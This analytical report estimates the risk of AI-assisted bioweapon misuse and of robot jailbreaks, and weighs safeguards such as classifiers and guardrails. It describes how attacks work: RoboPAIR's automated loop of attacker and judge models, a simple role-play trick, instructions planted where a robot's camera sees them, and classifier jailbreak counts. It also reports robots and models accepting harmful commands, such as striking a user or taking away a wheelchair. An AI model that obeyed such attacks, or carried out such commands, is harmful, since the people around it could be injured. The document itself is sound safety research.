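In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also dispute how much skill an attacker needs, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. Consistent with this, 55% of the trial's group without language models succeeded at a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. The result suggests that inexperience is a weaker barrier, but these participants picked up the skill without a chatbot, so no chatbot safeguard could have prevented it.

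Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that typing a question and getting a complete answer is starkly different from searching for the pieces of public information oneself, probably without success. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well someone can work out why a virology experiment has gone wrong, and in 2025 o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on it. The high score shows that o3 could provide much of what experts learn through practice, but novices in the trial, which included o3, had trouble using such knowledge.

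SecureBio exists to reduce this kind of risk, so its researchers are not neutral. But their argument about bad advice can be tested, because if it is right, novices will do better as the models' advice improves. The sceptics' strongest evidence concerns models that are now more than a year old.

### What Anthropic concluded about its 2026 models

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, CB-1 covers known weapons. As in the 2025 policy, the test is whether a model can give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 covers new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment, says a model crosses this threshold if it can replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need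 to design and deploy such a weapon.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the models as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July, and later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. MCNAIR reports that Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, and notes that this assessment depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run.

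Treating a model as CB-1 is a precaution, so it doesn't contradict the trial. The two also concern different models and, in part, different users. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. The trial therefore tested the people models probably help least. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about untrained ones.

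The CB-2 threshold has changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The 2026 wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, so a model that falls short of it could still be more dangerous than one that fell short of the old version.

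Outside opinion has also shifted. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence with contributions from 100 experts. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the report's biology section, says that AI's relationship with biological research changed fundamentally in the past year. But Hong and colleagues, citing the same report, say that too few studies have examined whether high test scores lead to better work in a laboratory.

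### From uplift to probability

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how the 0.3% yearly risk would change if AI passed various tests. The median expert thought it would rise to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The institute's study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that models had already done so, although the median respondent had not expected it until after 2030.

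In a follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, conducted after o3 had matched the virologists, the median forecast of the risk was still 0.3%, which suggests that the risk has not risen to 1.5%. The median forecaster also expected 27% of the trial's participants with language models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Forecasters seem to have expected models to pass the tests later than they did, and to provide more practical help once they had. After forecasters learned the trial's results, the median among those who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

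Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to suppose that 25% of people with models succeeded in a future trial, against 5% of those without. The median forecast for a large outbreak rose to 0.7%. But the forecasters' median prediction for the success rate with models was only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

Righetti's scenario assumes a larger change, in which AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers produce workable plans. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra damage at about $100 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower figures.

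| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance without the added AI capability | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker or very small group | 0.15% | 1.0% |
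| Righetti's reviewers, median | Epidemic from a lone attacker or very small group | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Each figure in the last column depends on an assumption about what AI can do, and Hong and colleagues did not find that mid-2025 models could do what Righetti assumed. Their confidence interval extends to about 11 more successes per 100 people on the core tasks, but those tasks were simpler than making a virus like influenza from start to finish. Righetti, who produced one of the more alarming estimates, is also a senior author of the trial, which provides the most reassuring evidence.

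His death tolls are middle estimates from a very wide range. The true figure is as likely to be below 14,000 as above it, but the range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Because it extends so much further up than down, the average over all the possibilities is well above 14,000. A funder who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible on average should use that higher number.

### How much of the added risk safeguards remove

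The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how protective measures would change their forecasts. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The forecast fell to 0.4% if leading models were closed (usable only through the developer's servers), companies had safeguards against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

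Together, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%. That figure is an upper limit for safeguards on models, because part of the reduction would come from screening DNA orders. Screening also protects against people who never used a chatbot or who got past its safeguards. The better screening works, the fewer attacks remain for the chatbot's refusals to prevent. When Transformer published its article in early 2026, US law did not require screening. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* has since listed a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

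Tests of classifiers give more direct evidence about jailbreaks. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that outsiders invited to break the first version found one universal jailbreak, an attack that works on most questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,700 hours of testing on an improved system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

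During development, Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts by testers against the older type of system and five in 569,000 against an intermediate version of the new one, so the rate per attempt fell by about half. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

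These results don't directly measure the share of attacks that the safeguards prevent. Most people who want to start an epidemic are probably worse at jailbreaking than paid testers, which would make the safeguards more effective in practice than in the tests. But an attacker may not need eight detailed answers. A single reply could help someone stuck on one step, and Cunningham and colleagues did not claim to block every such reply. They also work for the company whose system they tested.

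### What the safeguards cost

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or nearly four extra refusals per 1,000.

Cunningham and colleagues greatly reduced the computation the new system needs by checking every conversation with a very light classifier and sending only suspicious ones to a heavier one. The system uses less than a fortieth of the computation of a single-classifier design, which itself used about 50% more than the first generation. On those figures, it would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary traffic.

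At that rate, a company with hundreds of millions of conversations would still refuse many honest questions, probably mostly from biologists and chemists. If refusals delay work on vaccines, some of the harm will be to people's health. Building the system also takes staff time that could have gone to other safety work. Cunningham and colleagues' paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic.

These running costs are still small compared with the damage in Righetti's scenario. Safeguards that prevented just 1% of the extra $100 billion in expected harm a year would save about $1 billion annually. The case for safeguards is therefore strong if anything like his scenario is possible and attackers have no equally good model without them.

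### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model's files, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses. According to reports in 2026, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The lag may be different for virology, but if it is the same, any dangerous capability that a closed model's safeguards block will be freely available about four months later.

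If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, they would have matched the models in Hong and colleagues' trial by the end of 2025. Whatever help those models could give would then already be available from open-weight models, so safeguards on today's closed models can withhold only the abilities that have appeared since.

Suppose a closed model crosses Righetti's threshold and adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Perfect safeguards would prevent about 4,000 deaths in total if all attackers switched to an open-weight model four months later. Safeguards that stopped only half of the attackers would prevent about 2,000. With the reviewers' lower estimate of 6,000 added deaths a year, these figures fall to 2,000 and 1,000. If AI gives attackers no practical help, the safeguards would prevent no deaths.

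The totals could be higher because some people won't switch. Someone acting on impulse may try a popular chatbot and give up when it refuses. AI will also keep improving, so safeguards on closed models would delay each new danger. Righetti estimates that if AI also helped attackers to discover new viruses, expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year. Delaying that further rise by four months would prevent about 12,000 deaths.

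A delay is also more valuable if other people use the time to prepare. Governments could enforce screening of DNA orders or get better at detecting outbreaks before the capability spreads. If they do nothing, the safeguards postpone the danger and then stop helping against anyone willing to download a model.

### Where the next dollar would help

Much of this work is already funded. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of that will pay for medical research rather than safeguards. Still, a donor who gives a large AI company $1 million for its classifiers is unlikely to fund much that the company would not have paid for itself.

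The estimates above therefore describe the value of having safeguards at all. Improving them is worth less, because an extra year of work on a classifier that already defeats most testers affects only the attackers who would still get through it and would not use an open-weight model instead.

Outside funders may do more good by funding biosecurity work other than AI safeguards. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Batalis agreed that closing basic gaps in biosecurity offers the best return. Screening DNA orders, for instance, works whichever AI model an attacker used.

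One AI measure Manheim suggests is leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data. Developers of open-weight models could do this too. Nobody could jailbreak a model into revealing what it had never learned, though someone with the right data could train the knowledge back in. The models would be less useful to researchers who study those diseases, but Manheim suspects the tradeoff is worth it.

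## Estimating the harm that robot jailbreaks can cause today

Researchers can attack a real robot and watch what it does, so robot jailbreaks are easier to study than deliberate epidemics. Their experiments show that the attacks often work, but much less about how often people would get hurt outside a laboratory, or how badly.

### What RoboPAIR achieved

RoboPAIR, the 2024 attack on three robot systems, automates the search for a jailbreak. One language model writes a request and the robot's model answers it. Two more models score the answer from one to ten, one on whether it amounts to a jailbreak and the other on whether the robot could run the commands in it. The attacking model receives both scores and tries again, for up to ten rounds. RoboPAIR builds on PAIR, a chatbot attack that has no check on commands.

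Robey and colleagues gave each system seven harmful tasks and tried each task five times. The Jackal, a small wheeled research robot with GPT-4o as its planner, complied with direct requests in one of 35 trials (3%), and the Go2 robot dog did so in three (9%). The RoboPAIR jailbreak succeeded in all 35 trials on each robot, while the PAIR jailbreak succeeded in five on the Jackal and 17 on the Go2.

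An attacker wouldn't have needed RoboPAIR, though. A simple trick with no automation worked in 32 of 35 trials on the Jackal and 34 on the Go2. Robey and colleagues concluded that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned", even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In their survey of threats to robots, Huang and colleagues list two limitations of automated attacks: the computation they need and the access they require to the target model. The simple trick avoids that computation, but an attacker still needs access to the robot.

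Physical access was the bigger obstacle in these experiments. Both robots required it, and the researchers spoke their prompts to the Go2 through Unitree's phone app. Like the owner of the flamethrower-carrying Thermonator, someone who already has the robot and its app gains little from a jailbreak.

The third system, NVIDIA's Dolphins, is a language model for self-driving cars. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on Dolphins too, but the model only received short video clips and wrote driving plans, so no car moved.

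### Later experiments

Most of the later studies took place in simulated homes, where a robot's dangerous actions can't hurt anyone. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) found the lowest success rates. They tested six chatbot jailbreaks on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each of which controlled a robot in 45 simulated rooms. Depending on the model, the robot completed 0.59% to 3.66% of the tasks that would harm a person and 1.32% to 14.91% of those that would damage the surroundings.

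The jailbreaks seem to have made the models less likely to write a complete harmful plan. When Liu and colleagues asked plainly for harm to a person, the models wrote a complete plan in 7% to 63% of cases. With the jailbreaks, the rate dropped for every model, to between 1% and 21%. Some of these attacks disguise a request by translating it or writing it in a cipher, which may have made the task harder for the models to follow. Liu and colleagues still describe the robots as highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their averages don't support that well, although the best of the six attacks may have produced complete plans more often than a plain request did.

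The low completion rates don't prove the robots were safe either. Four of the five models completed only about two-thirds of ordinary household tasks, and the fifth completed 5%. The simulator also doesn't support every action, so a plan that failed there might work in a real kitchen.

Attacks designed for robots succeed more often. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried five of them on a GPT-4o robot in the same simulator. They used 300 detailed instructions for creating hazards such as fires, electric shocks and poisonings, and counted an attack as successful only if the hazard existed at the end. With no added safeguard, the attacks succeeded 47.74% of the time on average. RoboPAIR succeeded 49.66% of the time, compared with 100% in 2024. Its 2024 rate therefore doesn't carry over to every robot and task, but the drop doesn't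 show that models have become safer, because the robots and tasks were different.

Only one of these later studies used a real robot. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked a robot arm that used GPT-4o as its planner. They assumed an attacker in a place such as a factory or shopping centre who could instruct the robot and observe its surroundings but had no inside knowledge of its model. These conditions are much closer to the office lobby example than RoboPAIR's were.

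The researchers tried 20 harmful commands, including striking the user's head, spilling liquid on a keyboard and copying private emails. Eighteen got past the safeguards, and the arm carried out 12. In one trial, it moved to the user and clipped the user's hair with its gripper.

The "user" was a toy, and water stood in for a toxic liquid. The researchers also gave the model the positions of objects so that errors in perception wouldn't affect the test. A real attacker couldn't count on the model having this information. The arm's built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles stayed on throughout. They didn't prevent the 12 actions, but they would probably have reduced the force of a blow.

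An attacker may not need to speak to the robot. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, placed written instructions in simulated scenes where the robot's camera would see them, for example on a wall. The attack succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-4o and 75% against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Under their formal definition, an attack succeeds once the planted request gets past the robot's safety check, before the robot does any damage.

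The same method could keep a robot from doing its legitimate work. It cut Qwen3-VL's success at planning ordinary tasks by about 77%. An idle robot costs a warehouse money, but in a hospital it could delay someone's medicine.

All of these experiments used a language model as a planner. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that robot foundation models also inherit weaknesses from the language models inside them. *JailWAM* (2026) describes simulated attacks on several models of this kind. Its success rate combines "motion failures" with a more serious category, "catastrophic risk", which does not refer to thousands of deaths. Some of the successes may therefore be robots that moved badly and hurt nobody.

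| Experiment | Setting | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, Go2 | Real robot dog | The robot performed the requested action | 35 of 35 |
| Robey and colleagues, Jackal | Real wheeled robot | The robot acted on the harmful request | 35 of 35 |
| Robey and colleagues, Dolphins | Video clips, no car | The model wrote a dangerous driving plan | 35 of 35 |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated homes | The robot completed a task that harms a person | 0.59–3.66% |
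| Li, Kang and colleagues | Simulation | The planted request passed the safety check | 59% (GPT-4o), 75% (Qwen3-VL) |
| Huang, Yang and colleagues | Real robot arm, toy as victim | The arm carried out the command | 12 of 20 |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated homes | The hazard existed at the end | 47.74% on average |

### From a success rate to an injury

The success rate depends heavily on where researchers stop counting. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, divides an attack into four stages: the model accepts the harmful intent, its plan changes, it produces commands that the robot can run, and something happens in the physical world. It recommends reporting the results for planning and for physical consequences separately:

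planning success rate = tests in which the plan meets the attacker's goal ÷ all tests

execution success rate = tests in which the final situation meets the attacker's goal ÷ all tests

Simulations by Huang, Yang and colleagues show that attacks can get past a robot's safeguards much more often than the robot then achieves the harmful goal. Their attack got past the safeguards on a robot using Phi-4, a small open model, 98.1% of the time. The robot achieved the harmful goal in 46.9% of those cases, or about 46% of all attempts. With GPT-4o, fewer attempts got past the safeguards (93.2%), but the robot achieved the goal in 77.6% of those cases, or about 72% of all attempts.

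In these tests, the more capable model was therefore more dangerous after a jailbreak. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025. A robot with a current model might complete more of the harmful tasks, but it might also refuse more of them.

Software agents don't have the same trouble with the later stages, because harmful code can run as soon as the agent writes it, while a robot still has to find the object, reach it and keep hold of it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites two studies that found AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, significantly easier to jailbreak than the models inside them. In another study it cites, putting a model inside a coding agent raised the attack success rate by a factor of 1.6 on average.

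Even an execution rate doesn't measure how bad the outcome is. In the RoboPAIR experiment, the Go2 "delivered a bomb" by walking forward a metre and sitting down, with no actual bomb involved. In the Jackal's version of the task, the robot looked around a laboratory and named the place where an explosion would do the most damage. Robey and colleagues were right to count these as failures of the model, because it interpreted the request correctly and complied. But an attacker would still have had to build the bomb, which is the hard part, and could then have planted it in a rucksack without using a robot.

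Most of the other tasks also needed something else to go wrong before anyone got hurt. A robot that blocks an emergency exit is dangerous only during an emergency. Entering a forbidden zone may harm nobody, and secretly photographing people invades their privacy without physically hurting them. Of the seven tasks the researchers gave both robots, only colliding with a person and knocking shelves onto one would injure somebody directly.

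The collision task matters most for the robots people can already buy. The researchers got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into anything in its path. The collision would probably only bruise a healthy adult, but an older person who fell could break a hip, which is sometimes fatal.

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) points out that individually safe steps can combine into a dangerous sequence. The harm also depends on the robot's surroundings, so a laboratory result may understate it as well as exaggerate it.

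### Harm without a jailbreak

Some robots might do serious harm without any deception. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested several language models on situations a robot might meet in a home or workplace. These included harmful tasks based partly on FBI reports of abuse involving technology, such as stalking with tracking tags and spy cameras.

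*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (King's College London, 2025) reports that every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. People who rely on these aids compare losing them to having a leg broken. Several models also called it acceptable or feasible for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife at office workers, photograph someone in the shower without consent, or steal credit card information.

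"At least one command" is a low bar for failure, and it doesn't show how often the models would approve harmful commands in general. The researchers tested only what the models approved, and a robot may fail to carry out an approved command, such as brandishing a knife. "Feasible" is also a weaker answer than "acceptable", since a model can correctly judge that a robot could do something without endorsing it. The paper first appeared in 2024, so the models are old. The results on mobility aids are still worrying, because taking someone's cane requires little skill and leaves them unable to walk safely.

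In Lindahl (2025), Carnegie Mellon's account of the work, Hundt says that robots can't yet reliably refuse or redirect harmful commands. If so, the danger extends well beyond people who know how to jailbreak a model. Azeem and colleagues discuss domestic abusers who might use a robot to watch, threaten or injure a partner. Such an abuser may own the robot, know the password and live in the same house, and so would already have the physical access that was the main obstacle in the RoboPAIR attacks.

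They also tested accidents, such as a misstatement that leads a robot to contaminate food machinery. An estimate of the harm from jailbreaks should leave out these accidents, along with harmful requests that a robot would have accepted without a jailbreak. But training a model to recognise that taking someone's wheelchair is dangerous could prevent harm from accidents and ordinary requests as well as from jailbreaks, so the case for that training is stronger than it would be if jailbreaks were the only concern.

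### Taking control without persuading the model

Some attackers can bypass the language model. In 2025, the security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported that a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot gave intruders full control of its computer. They also found that the robot sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Two 2026 entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concern further flaws in Unitree products (CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640).

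Someone with full control of the G1's computer can operate the robot without the language model, so training the model to refuse wouldn't stop them. This limits the harm that work on jailbreaks can prevent. If a manufacturer fixed every jailbreak but left open a flaw that gives this control, a skilled attacker would use the flaw.

However, exploiting a software flaw usually takes technical knowledge, at least until someone publishes a tool that automates it, while anyone who can speak to a robot can try to jailbreak it. A teenager in a shopping centre is much more likely to try to jailbreak a robot by telling it that it's in a film than to break into its computer over Bluetooth.

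### Recorded injuries

There appears to be no public record of a robot jailbreak injuring anyone. In the experiments described here, the victims were toys or simulated people, or the researchers tested only what the models wrote. The Unitree research showed that intruders could take control of the robots, but it gave no evidence that anyone had used that control to hurt a person.

No injuries from robot jailbreaks have been recorded, which puts a loose limit on how common the most serious cases have been. RoboPAIR became public in October 2024, about two years ago. If recognised injuries had averaged 1.5 a year since then, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%, so the true rate of recognised injuries was probably lower.

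The record leaves out injuries that nobody recognised as the result of an attack. An investigator may blame a malfunction when a robot hits someone, especially if nobody saved the conversation. The record is also better evidence that robot jailbreaks have caused little harm in the past two years than that they will stay rare over the next ten, because few members of the public have yet had a chance to talk to a robot strong enough to hurt them.

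### Harm per event and the number of attempts

As in the lobby example, ordinary alternatives limit how much a jailbroken robot adds to an attacker's abilities. Small drones are cheap, can fly over fences and carry a load, and don't need to be jailbroken. In Nice in 2016, a man killed 86 people with a hired lorry, far more than any robot in these experiments could kill. A jailbreak adds most when the robot is already somewhere the attacker can't easily go, such as a locked ward or a stranger's home.

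For the kinds of robots in these experiments, a reasonable estimate of the harm from a successful attack ranges from no injury to about ten deaths. This is a judgement based on what the robots can do, because nobody has data on real attacks. Most successful attacks would probably cause minor harm, such as a broken object, a privacy violation or a bruise. One death is plausible if a robot knocks over a frail person or drops something heavy on someone. About ten deaths would require unusual circumstances, such as a fire at night in an occupied building.

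The range leaves out road vehicles. A self-driving lorry controlled by a jailbroken model could kill as many people as the attacker in Nice did, but Dolphins' written plans do not come close to demonstrating this. Even that death toll would be far below the thousands that count as catastrophic, which fits Robey and colleagues' view that the technology does not yet pose a truly catastrophic risk.

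The main unknown is how often people would try to jailbreak robots. If one successful attack in 100 kills someone, ten successful attacks a year would cause about one death a decade, while 100,000 would cause 1,000 deaths a year. The experiments leave less uncertainty about how often attempts succeed. Even the gap between Liu and colleagues' lowest rate and RoboPAIR's 100% is only about 170-fold, and much of it comes from differences in the attacks, the tasks and the definition of success.

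The number of chatbot jailbreaks is an unreliable guide to how many people will try to jailbreak robots. People jailbreak chatbots for fun because it's free, private and usually harmless. Someone jailbreaking a robot often has to stand near it, perhaps in view of its camera, and risks arrest if the robot hurts someone. That should deter most pranksters, but it would do less to deter an abusive partner at home.

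Robot makers may be able to collect better data. When a robot's model runs on the company's servers, as Google DeepMind's latest system does, the company could count the robots in use, the harmful requests it receives and how many of those requests succeed. Publishing those counts would narrow the estimate of harm more than another laboratory demonstration that a robot dog can be jailbroken.

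## Judging what extra robot safety work would achieve

Robot jailbreaks may cause little harm today, but extra work on defences could still be worthwhile if few people are doing it and the defences stop attacks. Few people do seem to be doing it. In simulation, a simple filter prevents more than half of the hazards that jailbreaks would otherwise create, but it hasn't been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

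### How much work already exists

Most research on defences concerns guardrails, separate programs that check a robot's instructions, plans or movements and block anything that looks dangerous. Wang and colleagues list 15 papers on guardrails, 13 of which first appeared between March 2025 and July 2026. At least six of the 15 describe general filters for models that read images and text, so the list overstates the work on robots. It also omits some robot guardrails, such as *PROTEA* (2026), which is for robots that plan with language models.

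Robot safety as a whole is a much larger field than jailbreak defence. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of robots' sensors, chips, motors, software and cloud services, alone has 38 authors from 31 universities, institutes and companies. They still think companies concentrate on precision and cost and treat security as an afterthought. The exception 80,000 Hours makes for fields with fewer than about 100 people might therefore apply to jailbreak defences, but not to robot safety as a whole.

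Work inside companies is harder to count. Google DeepMind has published the ASIMOV benchmarks, which test whether a model recognises physical danger, but outsiders can't tell from a benchmark how many people a company has working on the problem.

Public agencies have paid for some of the academic work. The US military research agency DARPA, the Army and the National Science Foundation helped fund RoboGuard, the guardrail described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025). The Army and the National Science Foundation also helped fund RoboPAIR.

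Biological safeguards probably receive much more money than work on robot jailbreaks, but nobody can calculate the difference because no total for spending on robot jailbreaks appears to be public. The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab alone has up to £300 million in government money and company commitments, though not all of it is for safeguards. Author counts, though a crude measure of staff, also suggest a gap. The RoboGuard paper has five authors and Wang and colleagues' comparison of guardrails has six, while Anthropic's paper on its improved classifiers has 29.

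### How RoboGuard checks a plan

A guardrail for a robot has to judge a plan against the robot's surroundings, and RoboGuard does this in two stages. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and describes the functions the robot can use. A second language model then uses the robot's map of nearby people, objects and rooms to turn those rules into specific ones for that place. Because this model doesn't work from the user's request, it is much harder for a user to jailbreak.

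The specific rules are in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen. If there is a person and a doorway nearby, the model might write:

G ¬goto(person) ∧ G (goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway))

G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The robot must never go to the person, and if it goes to the doorway, it must eventually leave.

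In the second stage, a conventional program translates the robot's plan into the same language and checks it step by step. If the plan breaks a rule, the program replaces it with one that follows the rules. This stage involves no persuasion or guesswork, so it catches any plan that breaks the rules as written.

However, the rules can be wrong. In Ravichandran and colleagues' doorway example, the robot must leave "immediately" according to the model's explanation, but only "eventually" according to its formula. A robot that blocked a fire exit for an hour and then moved would satisfy the formula. The map can also be wrong, since robots misperceive their surroundings and attackers can deceive their sensors.

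Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation with ten versions of each of the seven harmful tasks from the RoboPAIR experiments, in three kinds of environment. RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attack could adapt to the guardrail and had access to its internal state, it succeeded 5.2% of the time. Removing the second model's step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate in the simulated office building from 4.3% to 12.8%.

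On a real Jackal robot, all 35 RoboPAIR attempts succeeded without the RoboGuard guardrail and none succeeded with it. With RoboGuard, the robot also completed all ten safe tasks, both in simulation and in reality. But ten tasks are too few to show that RoboGuard rarely blocks safe ones. A guardrail that wrongly blocked one safe task in ten on average would still have a 35% chance of letting all ten through.

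### Six guardrails on the same test

RoboGuard did much worse in Wang and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of six guardrails on the same simulated household robot. RoboPAIR attacks created the intended hazard 49.66% of the time without a guardrail and 29.35% of the time with RoboGuard. That is a reduction of about 41%, compared with about 98% in Ravichandran and colleagues' own simulation.

The difference may come from the tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard three rules, on privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas, which closely matched the seven harmful tasks in their test. Their robot mostly moved around and inspected things. Wang and colleagues' robot handled household objects and could start fires or poison someone, so a guardrail had to recognise many more kinds of danger.

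The comparison measured how often each guardrail stopped attacks and how often it blocked harmless requests. The table gives some results for a robot that used GPT-4o, averaged over five kinds of attack.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks that still created the hazard | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.74% | None |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 35.55% | 3.36% |
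| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The wording of the request | 20.10% | 2.68% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The written plan | 21.18% | 21.67% |
| EMBGuard | The written plan | 19.62% | 31.10% |
| RoboSafe | Each action, against rules a language model writes | 5.75% | 91.00% |

RoboSafe stopped the most attacks, but it also refused nine out of ten harmless requests, which would make a robot useless. *RoboSafe* (2025) presents the same guardrail more favorably. It describes a test in which a real robot arm was given two dangerous tasks, swinging a knife and dropping a wooden cube from a height where it might hit someone. The guardrail stopped the arm both times, after the arm had picked up the object. This is encouraging, but a guardrail that blocked everything would also have passed the test.

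Llama Guard 3 Vision offers a much better tradeoff when applied to the wording of the request. It prevents 58% of the hazards and blocks fewer than 3% of safe tasks. Even that refusal rate may be too high if attacks are rare. Suppose robots receive a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. At the rates in the table, the filter would prevent about 28 hazards and refuse nearly 27,000 harmless requests, or almost 1,000 for every hazard prevented. An owner might accept that many refusals if the hazard were a fire, but probably not if it were a bruise.

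Robot safeguards may also have room to improve. Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary chatbot traffic, about a fiftieth of Llama Guard's rate on safe robot tasks. The two tests measure different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much improvement is possible.

Safety filters also delay safe tasks. Llama Guard and EMBGuard added less than a second to each one, while RoboGuard added 7.59 seconds and RoboSafe 22.81. Checking the request first also stops an attack sooner. A filter that checks the plan has to wait until the robot has finished planning, and one that checks each action may not block an attack until the robot has begun to move.

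Wang and colleagues obtained the same ranking of guardrails when they replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3.2, so the results don't depend on one model. The overall ranking, which puts Llama Guard's request filter first, is less informative because it averages five scores with equal weight, so speed counts as much as the share of hazards prevented. The attacks also targeted the robot's model and did not adapt to the guardrail. Someone who knew a filter was checking their request could reword it until it passed, and protection would then be lower than measured.

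PROTEA, which was not part of the comparison, tries to make the safety check easier. A home contains too many objects for a model to consider every possible danger, so PROTEA checks only the objects in the current plan. It also keeps a memory of earlier steps, because an action that is harmless on its own can be dangerous after another one. *PROTEA* reports that the approach was effective and that its developers implemented it with six language models. A funder could learn more by paying to add PROTEA to Wang and colleagues' comparison than by paying for a new guardrail.

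A robot could also ask a person when it is unsure. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that a robot won't always be unsure when it is in danger, and that one that asks too often would overwhelm its operators and slow its work. The alternative is a guardrail that acts by itself, but for a general-purpose robot it would need to recognize danger in every setting where the robot works, which is much harder than filtering seven known tasks.

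### Protection that carries over from chatbots

Safeguards for chatbots already protect robots to some extent. The GPT-4o planner in Ravichandran and colleagues' simulation had no guardrail at first, yet it rejected 98.75% of harmful requests that contained no deception. Its ordinary training seems to have carried over to planning for robots. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which was designed for conversations about images, outperformed guardrails designed for robots.

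Jailbreaks remove much of this protection, as RoboPAIR's 92.3% success rate against the same planner shows. But that is a reason to make language models harder to jailbreak in general, which would help both chatbots and robots. Money set aside for robot safety should go to dangers that chatbot research is unlikely to address.

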